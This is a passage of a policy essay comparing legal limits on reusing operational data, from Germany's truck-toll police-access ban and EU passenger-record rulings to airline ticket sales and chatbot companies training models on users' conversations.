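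The Privacy Act of 1974 sets a compatibility rule for federal agencies. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them, except for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish each routine use in the Federal Register and give the public 30 days to comment. Agencies write these notices themselves, and the Act doesn't list factors for them to weigh. Courts can demand more than a published notice. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes. The Act does not cover records held by private companies, so it could not have stopped Equifax's sales.

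### Is the test too elastic or too strict?

Critics have a good argument that the test is too elastic, because companies apply it to themselves. The same managers who want the new use decide how much each factor counts, and outsiders may never see their reasoning. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* notes that there has been little guidance on the test beyond the factors themselves.

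Austrian Post's experience supports this criticism. Its data protection manager and data protection officer reviewed the party scores with the departments involved. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), they wrongly concluded that the scores were not personal data, and so never considered whether they were sensitive. The court counted the review in the company's favor when it set the fine, but still found gross negligence. The review concerned Article 9, but a company can make the same kind of mistake when it judges compatibility. The press exposed the scores, and the final judgment came more than seven years later.

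Supporters of a flexible test reply that nobody can list every useful purpose in advance. A stricter rule might require new consent for each purpose. The researchers who estimated wealth in Rwanda got consent from the people they surveyed, but their estimates also covered the phone network's other users. If everyone had to agree first, such a project would take much longer, and those who agreed might differ from those who did not. Consent works even less well for detecting fraud, since a customer who bypasses the electricity meter will not agree to let the utility look for theft.

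These costs are real, but lawmakers could avoid most of them while making the rest of the test less flexible. Research already has its own exception. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as the GDPR is formally called, keeps nearly the same factors and also lists cases in which a new purpose counts as compatible by law. Legislators can debate and vote on such a list, but they never see a company's private assessment. A utility that looks for stolen electricity should pass the existing test.

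The Austrian courts rejected the parcel marketing, which is good evidence that the compatibility test can stop a profitable use even when the data are not sensitive and the likely harm is small. It does not show how many similar uses companies approve without challenge. The test's flexibility seems to do the most damage before a regulator gets involved. Requiring companies to publish each assessment before the new use starts would address that without banning any research.

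The European Commission has proposed changes that would mostly loosen the rules. According to the Austrian authority's newsletter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025), they would remove the compatibility test in certain cases. They would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organization that cannot identify the person it concerns. A company that buys scores for clusters of homes, without names or any means of finding them, could then have a stronger argument that the GDPR does not apply to it.

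## Limits that held and limits that failed

A limit on reuse holds when someone tries to get data for a new purpose and the limit stops them, so an untested promise does not count. For example, the Postal Service denies any plan to share ballot-mail records with the Department of Homeland Security, but courts blocked the mandatory part of its program before anyone could find out whether the denial was true.

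Limits that held can be compared by how long the reuse lasted, who stopped it and what access remained. Under California's confidentiality statute, a judge stopped Sacramento's zip-code searches only after about a decade, but police can still ask about individual customers.

### Germany's truck-toll law

Germany charges heavy trucks a distance-based highway toll. To calculate it, the operator, Toll Collect, records each truck's license plate and route, and the time and place of payment. Enforcement checks can add a picture of the truck and the driver's name. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a legal analysis by the German parliament's research service, points out that this data could reveal the movements of a truck or its driver.

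The toll law forbids every use of the data except those it lists. The first version simply limited use to collecting the toll and checking payment. In August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach still ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about a stolen container truck. The court read the ban narrowly, in light of police powers in the code of criminal procedure.

Parliament closed that gap in 2004, at the suggestion of the federal data protection commissioner. It added a sentence that forbids anyone to transmit, use or seize the data under any other law. Without that sentence, police could have used an exception in Germany's general data protection law, which also had a purpose limitation rule but exempted the prosecution of crimes and even administrative offenses.

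In a 2005 case, a truck driver had used his vehicle to kill someone, and investigators could not use the toll data. The research service thought the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a capital crime, because the state has a duty to prosecute. It saw too little evidence that this was such a case, but still suggested that parliament consider adopting the exceptions in general data protection law.

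The general exception would have gone much further than the killing justified, since it covered minor offenses too. Parliament could instead have let a judge release one truck's records in a homicide case. The main drawback of the use bar is that it blocks both modest individual requests and bulk searches of every truck's movements.

Politicians and police kept trying to open the toll data. *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, objects to a federal interior minister's plan for a bill to lift the bar. The group says parliament approved the toll system only on condition that the bar applied. During coalition talks in November 2013, another interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, demanded access for the security services, according to The Local's *Friedrich* (2013). A year later, when the government proposed a toll for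 passenger cars, the Federal Criminal Police Office asked for police access to the data from that toll as well.

The next attempt came in June 2017, when Baden-Württemberg's interior minister, Thomas Strobl, sought truck-toll data for criminal investigations and said data protection must not become an accomplice to capital crimes. The state's data protection commissioner replied that parliament had deliberately chosen a strict limit (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz* (2017)). The state's justice minister then raised the idea with colleagues from the other states. Herbert Mertin of Rhineland-Palatinate, who chaired their meeting, rejected it as a broken promise because the government had sworn that the data would be used only for billing (DW's *Traceable on the autobahn?* (2017)).

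The ban remained in place after the toll law's amendment of December 1, 2025. The amending act, *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), does not change the sentences that impose it. Toll Collect's privacy notice, *Data protection*, lists the federal logistics office, an Austrian toll company and payment firms among the recipients of data, but not the police.

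The permitted uses have grown, though. A 2021 German government bill extended the bar to new data flows but also replaced "business statistics" with the broader "statistical purposes" among the permitted uses. Toll Collect now uses anonymized data for statistics and traffic management, and some data with names replaced by codes to improve traffic flow and road safety. The company says on another of its web pages that it uses all data "exclusively for billing", which is no longer accurate.

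The 2025 amendment also lets enforcement staff collect more data from the device in a truck, including up to ten hours of changes in its operating state, with the time and place of each. If parliament lifts the ban, police will get more data than they would have in 2005.

Parliament closed the gap in the law with an amendment a little over a year after the Gummersbach order. Few other limits on operational data have survived so many open attempts to remove them.

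### Airline passenger records in the EU

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, including details such as the itinerary and payment method. A 2016 EU directive requires them to send the records for flights into and out of the EU to a police unit in each country. These units screen every passenger for links to terrorism and serious crime. Legislators approved this screening openly, so it is not function creep in Koops's sense. The dispute was over whether it violated fundamental rights.

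A Belgian human-rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law in July 2017. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in October 2019, and the answer came on June 21, 2022. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the court's press release, explains that the directive is valid only if governments interpret their powers under it narrowly:

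- They may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. Improving border controls and fighting illegal immigration are not allowed.
- They may cover all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise they have to pick particular routes, travel patterns or airports and review the choice regularly.
- They may keep everyone's records for six months, but after that only those of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. A general retention period of five years is unlawful.
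- After a passenger has traveled, police need approval from a court or an independent authority to get the record, except in urgent cases.

The court also restricted how the screening works. Police units may compare passengers with databases of people or objects authorities are looking for, or with "pre-determined" criteria. They may not use self-learning AI that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, traces this ban to the word "pre-determined", since criteria that a system rewrites as it runs were not set in advance.

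The ban's wording may not cover a model that engineers train once and officials review and freeze before use. But the court also required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, and that judges be able to examine the criteria. A model that combines thousands of weak signals, as models that predict loan repayment from phone records do, would have trouble meeting either requirement.

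The court also noted a "fairly substantial number" of false positives in 2018 and 2019. Such errors are expected when a system searches all air passengers for rare behavior. The court said the system's suitability depends essentially on people checking each match.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, regrets in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive survived. EDRi is right that the central practice continues. Police still screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU and may keep the records for six months. The ruling came almost five years after the association sued. It considerably narrowed how the records can be reused, but left national courts and police units to apply the new limits.

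### The airlines' ticket clearinghouse

In the United States, the Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC) settles payments between travel agencies and airlines, so it has to process a record of each ticket an agency sells. Nine airlines own it, including United, Delta and Lufthansa. Through its Travel Intelligence Program, ARC charged government agencies to search the ticket records.

Four members of Congress described the program in a November 2025 letter to the chief executives of ARC's owners (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025). The database held about 722 million ticket transactions covering 39 months of past and future travel, and agents could search it by name or credit card number. They could also set up recurring searches that alerted them when someone booked a matching ticket, which let them follow a person's future travel without a judge's approval. The FBI got records from ARC with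 only a written request.

The program did not cover tickets bought directly from an airline. An agency needed a subpoena or court order to get those records. Two passengers in the same row could have different protection because one had booked through Expedia.

An ARC spokesperson said the program began after the September 11, 2001 attacks. *The Lever* exposed it in May 2025 in an investigation that Truthout reprinted as *Airlines Collect Passenger Data and Sell It to ICE, Other Federal Agencies*. The article traces federal contracts back to 2017, so the sales ran for at least eight years.

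Travelers had little chance to object. ARC told agencies not to say where they got the data, according to 404 Media's *Airlines Don’t Want You to Know They Sold Your Flight Data*. People could opt out, as a reporter did for 404 Media's *How to Opt-Out of Airlines Selling Your Travel Data to the Government*, but the reporter thought most didn't know about the sales.

The government's own checks did not work either. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) admitted to Wyden that it had bought the data without first completing the privacy impact assessment that federal law requires. It had also skipped the legal review that its own policy called for to determine whether the purchase needed a warrant. The IRS completed the assessment only after Wyden asked about it in June 2025.

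On November 12, 2025, ARC told its customers that the program would end that year. Months of press coverage and complaints from Congress may have prompted the decision, but the lawmakers' letter did not, because they sent it five days after the announcement. In its reply, quoted in 404 Media's *Airlines Will Shut Down Program That Sold Your Flights Records to Government* (2025), ARC said the program was "no longer aligned" with its goal of serving the travel industry.

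*Airlines Reporting Corp. says it’s ending sales of ticket data to police* (2025), an analysis on a travel-privacy site, suggests two commercial motives for the decision. Foreign airlines may have feared that privacy regulators at home would start asking what their American agents did with data. ARC also had reason to avoid upsetting airlines, since some had already begun settling payments directly with large travel agencies. Nobody outside the company can confirm these motives, but they are plausible because federal contracts brought ARC only about $700,000 in 2024, very little compared with the business of more than 200 airlines.

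No court or regulator forced ARC to stop. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Ron Wyden and other lawmakers say that the Transportation Department has had sole authority to protect passenger data for more than 40 years and has never taken an enforcement action over privacy (Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026)). According to the travel-privacy analysis, the program probably did not break any US law. But in a proposed class action filed in Delaware, passengers accuse ARC and TD Bank of violating the Right to Financial Privacy Act by selling their data without warrants, subpoenas or notice (Top Class Actions (2026)). If the passengers win, ARC could not simply restart the sales when the publicity fades.

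ARC no longer sells its ticket records, but it still has them, and the government can still order it to hand them over. Immigration officials were also already getting travel data from another source when the sales ended. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, which summarizes news coverage, the Transportation Security Administration gave immigration authorities records on more than 31,000 travelers, leading to over 800 arrests by February 2026. The agency collects those records through Secure Flight, a program created in 2007 to check passengers against terrorism watchlists.

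### The order against information silos

Keeping each US government agency's records separate has informally limited the purposes they are used for. Each agency held the data it needed for its own programs, and other agencies had to justify a request for it. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against these "information silos". The order requires agency heads to give designated officials access to unclassified records, as far as the law allows, and to remove internal guidance that hinders sharing.

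The order's stated aim is to find waste and fraud, and separate databases can hide both. For example, one agency may keep paying a benefit to someone whom another agency has recorded as dead. But the order makes sharing the default, so officials now have to justify keeping a dataset separate rather than justify sharing it.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the Privacy Act still applies. The main appeals court rulings on the Act's strength concern a related dispute over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump set up on his first day in office. On August 12, 2025, a federal appeals panel voted 2 to 1 to lift an injunction barring DOGE from sensitive records at the Treasury, the Education Department and a third agency (Walsh, 2025, *Federal Appeals Court Ruling Allows DOGE Access to Education Department Data*). The majority held that the challengers had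 not shown they were likely to win under the Privacy Act or the law on agency procedure (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*).

The full appeals court reached a similar result for Social Security data on April 10, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reports that the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief.

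Both rulings were about temporary injunctions, so neither settled whether the access was lawful. They still matter a great deal because copying a database takes much less time than a lawsuit. People usually cannot prove harm until someone misuses their data, and by then a court may be unable to recover every copy.

Courts also depend on agencies to describe accurately what they share. In a case about the sharing of tax records, the IRS filed a supplemental declaration about how it had handled incomplete requests. The plaintiffs argued that its earlier descriptions had been inaccurate and possibly made in bad faith. In February 2026 the trial judge agreed to add the new declaration to the record for the appeal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*).

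### Nine kinds of control compared

The table includes one test of each kind of control.

| Control | Case | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use bar | German truck tolls | First wording failed; the 2004 wording held | About a year to fix |
| Warrant | Google location records | Generally required, but the Supreme Court left open whether bulk warrants are valid | Seven years from robbery to ruling |
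| Mission limit | Postal monitoring of protests | Failed until the press reported it | Two months for one search profile |
| Internal approval | Mail covers | Stopped little: officials approved 97% of outside requests | No outside stop |
| Request form | Sacramento electricity data | Failed; a judge enforced the statute behind it | About ten years |
| Consent or opt-out | Airline ticket sales | Failed; few travelers knew of the sales | At least eight years |
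| Retention limit | EU passenger records | Partly held: six months for most people instead of five years | Almost five years from lawsuit to ruling |
| Fine after the fact | Austrian Post | Courts upheld the violations and a €13 million fine | More than seven years |
| Never collecting the data | Google's move of Location History to users' devices | Held: Google says it can't answer geofence warrants for that data | Nine years after the first such warrant |

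The delays are not strictly comparable, because Austrian Post agreed to delete its party scores years before its fine was final. Google's case also only approximates never collecting data, because the company had held people's location history for years before it gave up its own copy.

The most effective controls gave the data holder no discretion. Toll Collect may not give police its records even when they have a good reason, and Google cannot search data it does not have. Internal approval and request forms were the least effective because they left the decision to people who worked with the requesters or had little reason to question them.

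Warrant requirements have held only in part. A judge can refuse a request for data only if the police have to make one. No judge was involved when the FBI could write to ARC for data or an agency could buy a subscription. A warrant rule therefore works well only if the law also stops whoever holds the data from selling or volunteering it.

### Why the results differ

Money could explain some of the sharing, since the government paid AT&T for Hemisphere searches and political parties bought Austrian Post's scores. But Sacramento's utility kept answering requests that it later called labor-intensive, and ARC earned very little from its program. Many holders seem to share data because it is easier than refusing. The travel-privacy analysis found no record of any airline challenging a government demand for passenger data in court.

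A data holder has more reason to refuse new uses of its data when refusal protects its main business. ARC ended its sales after they had become embarrassing to the airlines that owned it. Google risked losing users who stopped trusting it. A public utility whose customers cannot switch has no comparable reason to refuse.

Secrecy helps explain why some reuse of data lasted so long. Investigators kept Hemisphere out of court papers, and ARC kept its name out of agencies' reports. Publicity quickly ended the postal analysts' broadest searches, and ARC dropped its program six months after *The Lever* exposed it.

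Germany's ban on using toll data for police work makes it harder for police to get the data in secret. A minister who wants to allow it has to ask parliament to change the law and persuade the public, so journalists and the data protection commissioner hear about the plan before any data is shared. In Sacramento, a police officer who wanted utility records only had to send a form to an analyst at the utility.

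Even when people find out, someone has to be able to sue. The Ligue des droits humains could challenge the passenger-records law as an association, and *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* examines how the association used a national case to get a ruling from the EU's highest court. EPIC lost its case over postal monitoring because it could not show the required injury. The challengers in the Social Security case had a similar problem proving harm. In Austria a regulator could act without waiting for an injured customer, which helps a great deal when millions of people each suffer a small loss.

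A rule can also be worded so that the people it restricts get to decide what it means. Sacramento police could call a general interest in cannabis growers an "ongoing investigation", and postal analysts could start searching first and look for the required link to the mail afterward.

The toll law shows how precise the wording has to be. The Gummersbach court allowed a seizure under another law even though the toll law said "exclusively." The 2004 version explicitly bars seizure under any other law, so a court could not allow one without contradicting the text. The EU court took a different approach to passenger records. The term "serious crime" is still open to interpretation, but when police want a passenger's record after the trip, a court or independent authority usually has to agree that the crime qualifies.

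These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to tell which one matters. Germany's ban is clearly worded, there is a public procedure for changing it, and the operator has no evident reason to want police access. Any one of these might have been enough to make the ban hold.

### Refusals and reuse that nobody hears about

The strongest objection to this comparison is that known cases are a biased sample. Journalists investigate scandals, and courts hear disputes. If a utility employee tells an officer to come back with a warrant and the officer gives up, there may be no record of it. Weak controls such as internal approval could have stopped thousands of bad requests that never became public.

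The bias also works the other way. The public didn't notice the ticket sales for years, and similar programs may still be running. Programs that nobody exposes aren't counted as failures, so the known delays probably understate how long reuse can last. Nobody knows which gap is larger, and the table can't establish that, say, most opt-outs fail.

Some comparisons are less vulnerable to the problem of hidden cases because they hold most other things constant. A court could order a seizure under one wording of the toll law, but the next wording kept investigators out. Passengers on the same flight had different protection depending on where they bought their tickets. In Sacramento, a request form and a statute applied to the same lists, and only the statute stopped them.

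Mail covers are one of the few controls with a published approval rate, and that rate includes only requests from outside agencies. If every utility, carrier and clearinghouse published how many requests it received and refused, and on what grounds, researchers could measure how often each control works. These figures would still miss officers who never asked because they knew they would be refused, and that deterrence may be much of what a use bar achieves.

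## Model training as a new purpose

German officials who want to use toll data for a new purpose have to ask parliament to change a law, but a company that runs a chatbot lists the permitted uses of customer data in its own terms of service and can often add one by notifying its users. Several of the largest companies have done this in recent years, to train AI models on conversations or to choose advertisements.

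Chat logs are today's closest parallel to operational data. A chatbot has to receive a question to answer it, and the company has to store earlier messages if users want to continue an old conversation. Training happens later and isn't needed to answer the user's question. The company uses stored conversations to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model writes.

### Is training part of the service?

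Companies usually describe training as improving the service, and there is a good case for this. Phone carriers study cell-site records to find weak spots in their networks, and few customers would call that a new purpose. In a chatbot, the model is most of the service. If thousands of people correct the same mistake about tax deadlines, training on their conversations may stop the model from repeating it and so give those people better answers too.

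The argument that model training is a new purpose starts from what the training produces. A carrier's study leads to a decision about where to put a mast, whereas a general-purpose model can write software, discuss an illness or screen job applicants. The company can also rent the model to other businesses for uses nobody had thought of when users typed the messages it was trained on. The embeddings that Revolut makes from banking records raise a similar problem, because the bank creates them before anyone has chosen what to predict. As a stated purpose, "building a better model" is hardly more specific than "improving our services", which is too broad to compare with any later use.

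How far training departs from the data's original purpose depends on where the model is used. At a 2025 court hearing about Meta, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw a fundamental difference between AI that improves an existing service and a stand-alone model that anyone can use. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to the leading AI companies, which often run their chatbots on the same models they sell to businesses. For example, a chatbot conversation about a rash could help train a model that a bank later uses to answer customers.

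### What Opinion 28/2024 leaves open

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed AI training at the Irish regulator's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024. The opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The board wrote only that the test "may be relevant" to AI models and that national regulators should assess whether it applies.

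Most of the opinion concerns a separate requirement. Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is one, and another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company proceed without asking anyone's permission if it meets three conditions:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify.
2. The company needs the personal data. If a model trained without such data would achieve the same purpose, the company fails here.
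3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest.

The third condition depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data. According to the EDPB, mentioning AI development in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean people could reasonably expect it. The board also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice called it "doubtful" that product improvement could justify Meta's extensive processing of data that users did not expect it to use this way.

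Phone companies and banks would probably find the third condition harder to meet than chatbot companies would, because call detail records and card payments contain location and financial data. The board singles out both kinds of data as highly private information whose use in AI may seriously affect people.

Under the opinion, regulators should expect more than a vague purpose. A company should explain what type of model it is developing, what the model is supposed to do, and whether the company plans to sell it, but only as far as it knows these things at that stage. This requirement works well for a fraud detector but poorly for a general-purpose model, because the main concern about such a model's purpose is how it will be used later.

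Newer guidance has not filled the gap. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, which became final on November 10, tell companies to assess and document the three conditions before they start. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board published in July as a draft for consultation, confirm that purpose limitation applies when a company collects training data from the web. They do not cover data that an organization already holds, such as its customer records.

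In Ireland, where many of the large technology companies have their European headquarters, the Data Protection Commission tries to influence products before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary for the companies. The regulator can object before the harm is done, which the Austrian authority could not do with Austrian Post's party scores, but users do not take part in its talks with the companies.

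### The German ruling on Meta

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, starting on May 27. It also planned to use their interactions with its AI. A consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the use of the posts, and the court refused on May 23.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarizes the court's reasoning. The judges accepted that training could be a legitimate interest, and that Meta had considered alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and let users object before training began. Because the posts were already public, the court thought it less serious if the AI later reproduced something from them.

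The court divided the posts by date. Meta first announced training plans in June 2024, so people who posted from June 26 of that year onward could expect their posts to be used for training. The court found no such expectation for older posts. It said this kind of training went far beyond the general product improvements users might have had in mind. That finding supports the view that training a stand-alone model is a new purpose, although the judges made it while weighing interests rather than applying purpose limitation.

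Meta won on the older posts too, largely because users could object or make their posts private. They had about six weeks to do so. Someone who had posted in 2012 with no idea that AI training existed therefore had to notice an announcement and act on it. People who appeared in someone else's posts could not use the objection, since only the account holder could make it. The court acknowledged this and judged that the remaining risk to them was low.

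The decision is a weaker precedent than it may look. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), it is final, but the judges made only a summary assessment in an urgent proceeding. The consumer organization had not focused on purpose limitation, and Meta had not relied on the compatibility test. The court said in passing that Article 6(4) does not itself supply a legal basis. If that is correct, a company that reuses its customers' data for training has to satisfy both the compatibility test and the separate requirement for a legal basis.

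The case also did not cover people's conversations with Meta's AI, because the consumer organization had limited its request to posts. The court's reasoning would not easily apply to chat logs, because most chats are private and a company could not argue that anyone could already read them. But it could argue that people who talk to an AI are more likely to expect the company to learn from the exchange. According to Taylor Wessing, the court suggested that a company may have to explain less when training improves the product that collected the data.

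### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position several times.

| Date | Text | What it did |
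|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | Added the AI article and redefined personal data and scientific research |
| February 2026 | First Council draft | Dropped both new definitions |
| April 2026 | Second Council draft | Rejected the AI article |
| May 2026 | Third Council draft | Brought back wording on legitimate interest for AI |
| October 2026 | Council negotiating position | Included an AI article, now numbered 88bis |

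The February deletions pleased digital-rights groups, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) shows. After the April change, Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. About five weeks later, by May 22, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that the wording had returned. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the surviving reforms as mostly confined to recitals, which explain an EU law and can guide judges but do not bind like its articles.

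The Council agreed on its position on October 21. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies could use personal data for AI without consent but would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights. People could object to the use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data, such as health information, could be in a training set only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

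None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The three institutions then have to negotiate a common text. The EU has adopted a separate part of the package that changes its AI Act, which the Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

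The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the Council's article a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over people who were never their customers and for data entered decades ago. noyb also says the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. It is mostly right about the safeguards, because the right to object already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. But its claim that companies would automatically prevail goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, which keeps the balancing test. Still, judges would probably treat the article as a sign that legislators consider training normally acceptable. The Cologne court had already given weight to the EU's stated ambition to lead in AI.

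Some of the people who would have to apply the change also oppose it. Of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

Two other parts of the package may matter more for operational data. One is a new rule on records that use codes instead of names. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, but under its text such records would not count as personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people in them. An AI developer might then buy coded call or payment records and train a model on them without the GDPR applying. If it passed the records to someone who could identify the customers, the GDPR would apply again.

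The Commission's proposed definition of scientific research would have allowed research with commercial aims, so a company could have tried to use the GDPR's research exception to train models without passing the compatibility test. The Council's first draft removed the definition, but the debate continued. In late September, Wyber (2026) was still warning in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that a definition in the GDPR could shape other EU laws.

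Article 88bis would settle only the legal basis for training. By Cornelißen's account, it does not address whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data, so that dispute would remain.

### How chat logs acquired other uses

Three large chatbot companies have terms that allow them to train on consumers' conversations unless the user turns this off. The table shows the terms they had announced by the end of 2025. Business customers generally had separate contracts that excluded training by default.

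| Company | How the terms developed | Default for adult consumers | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Added a way to turn training off in April 2023 | On | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Announced training on consumer chats in August 2025 | Switch preset to on | Five years with training on; 30 days with it off |
| Google (Gemini) | Renamed its activity setting "Keep Activity" in 2025 | On | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that human reviewers see; up to 72 hours with the setting off |

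Anthropic's change is the clearest example of a new use. The company had previously said it did not train on consumer chats by default. Existing users got a notice with a large button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch already set to allow training. They had until October 8, 2025, to choose, and the new terms covered only new chats and old ones they resumed. The change fits Koops's definition of function creep poorly, because the definition describes imperceptible change and Anthropic announced this one to every user. But a user who clicked through the notice also agreed to let the company keep their conversations about sixty times as long.

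AI companies then began using conversations for advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads that people see. Users could opt out only by not talking to the AI. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads, and it excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matched them to the current conversation and, if users allowed personalization, to earlier ones. The company said advertisers would not see users' chats.

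A lawsuit unrelated to its users' conduct prevented OpenAI from deleting chats as it had promised. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, but the company had to keep much of what it had already saved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

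The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, and the court limited who could see the logs. Even so, a company can honor a retention period only while it is free to delete the data. OpenAI would have had no chats to preserve if it had never stored them.

Police can ask for chats too. OpenAI's policy for American investigators follows the old distinction between address and contents. A subpoena may be enough for account details, but the company requires a warrant for what someone wrote. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported that federal investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the person behind particular ChatGPT prompts. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about the prompts. The agent didn't know the suspect's name, but the investigators were looking for one specific person, so this was much closer to an individual request than to a bulk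 search.

OpenAI also disclosed in August 2025 that it may contact the police without being asked. If its systems detect a user planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers read the conversation and may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Such a report could prevent a murder, but the practice requires the company to scan conversations for signs of danger. Because very few of its hundreds of millions of users plan violence, even an accurate scan can flag mostly harmless people, which is the base-rate problem. The results depend on how careful the reviewers are and on whether OpenAI keeps the category of reportable threats as narrow as it first announced.

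### The American approach to changed terms

The United States has no general rule of purpose limitation for private companies, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company might break consumer-protection law if it started using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

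The warning rested on earlier cases. In 2004, the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' information but rented it to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2023, the agency accused the genetic-testing company 1Health.io of changing its policy retroactively so that it could share previously collected data with more kinds of companies.

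Since the warning, two enforcement actions have concerned data reuse, though neither was about quietly rewritten terms. In January 2026, the FTC finalized an order against General Motors, which it accused of selling driving data without proper consent. The data went to consumer-reporting agencies, and insurers used it to set rates. In March 2026, the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid over allegations that the site had given an AI company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy.

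This approach protects people only as well as the original promise did. A company that promised not to train on chats and then secretly did so would be in trouble, but one whose terms had always allowed it to "develop new products" could say it broke no promise. A purpose that broad would itself be a problem under European law.

States have begun to require disclosure. A 2025 Connecticut law, in force since July 2026, requires companies to say in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. A 2024 California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Neither disclosure rule gives people a right to refuse, but both make it easier to catch a company in a false statement, which the FTC can then pursue.

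### How close the parallel is

Chatbot companies get their data much as postal services, phone carriers and electricity utilities do. People have to send messages to use an online chatbot, just as they have to give the carrier a number to make a call. The company holds the only complete log and writes the terms, often in words broad enough to cover products it hasn't developed yet. Chat logs can also reveal far more than most operational data. A utility has to infer from high usage that someone is ill, an inference Sacramento deputies failed to make about Alfonso Nguyen, but a chatbot user may describe the illness directly.

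However, chatbot users have better options than Nguyen, who could not choose another electricity company. They can turn training off, move to a competitor, or run an openly available model on their own computer, so that no company has a log. These options are less useful to people who never open the settings, because switching between the three companies in the table would not change the default. An employee or student may also have to use the chatbot their employer or school has chosen.

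The other difference is that training produces a model, not a result that singles people out, such as the list of addresses from Sacramento's searches or the score a lender's model gives each customer. The EDPB observes that models trained on personal data are often meant to draw conclusions about people other than those whose data was used, as the Rwandan wealth model did. Refusing to take part in training therefore does little to protect someone from what the model can infer, and one person's consent can affect many who were never asked.

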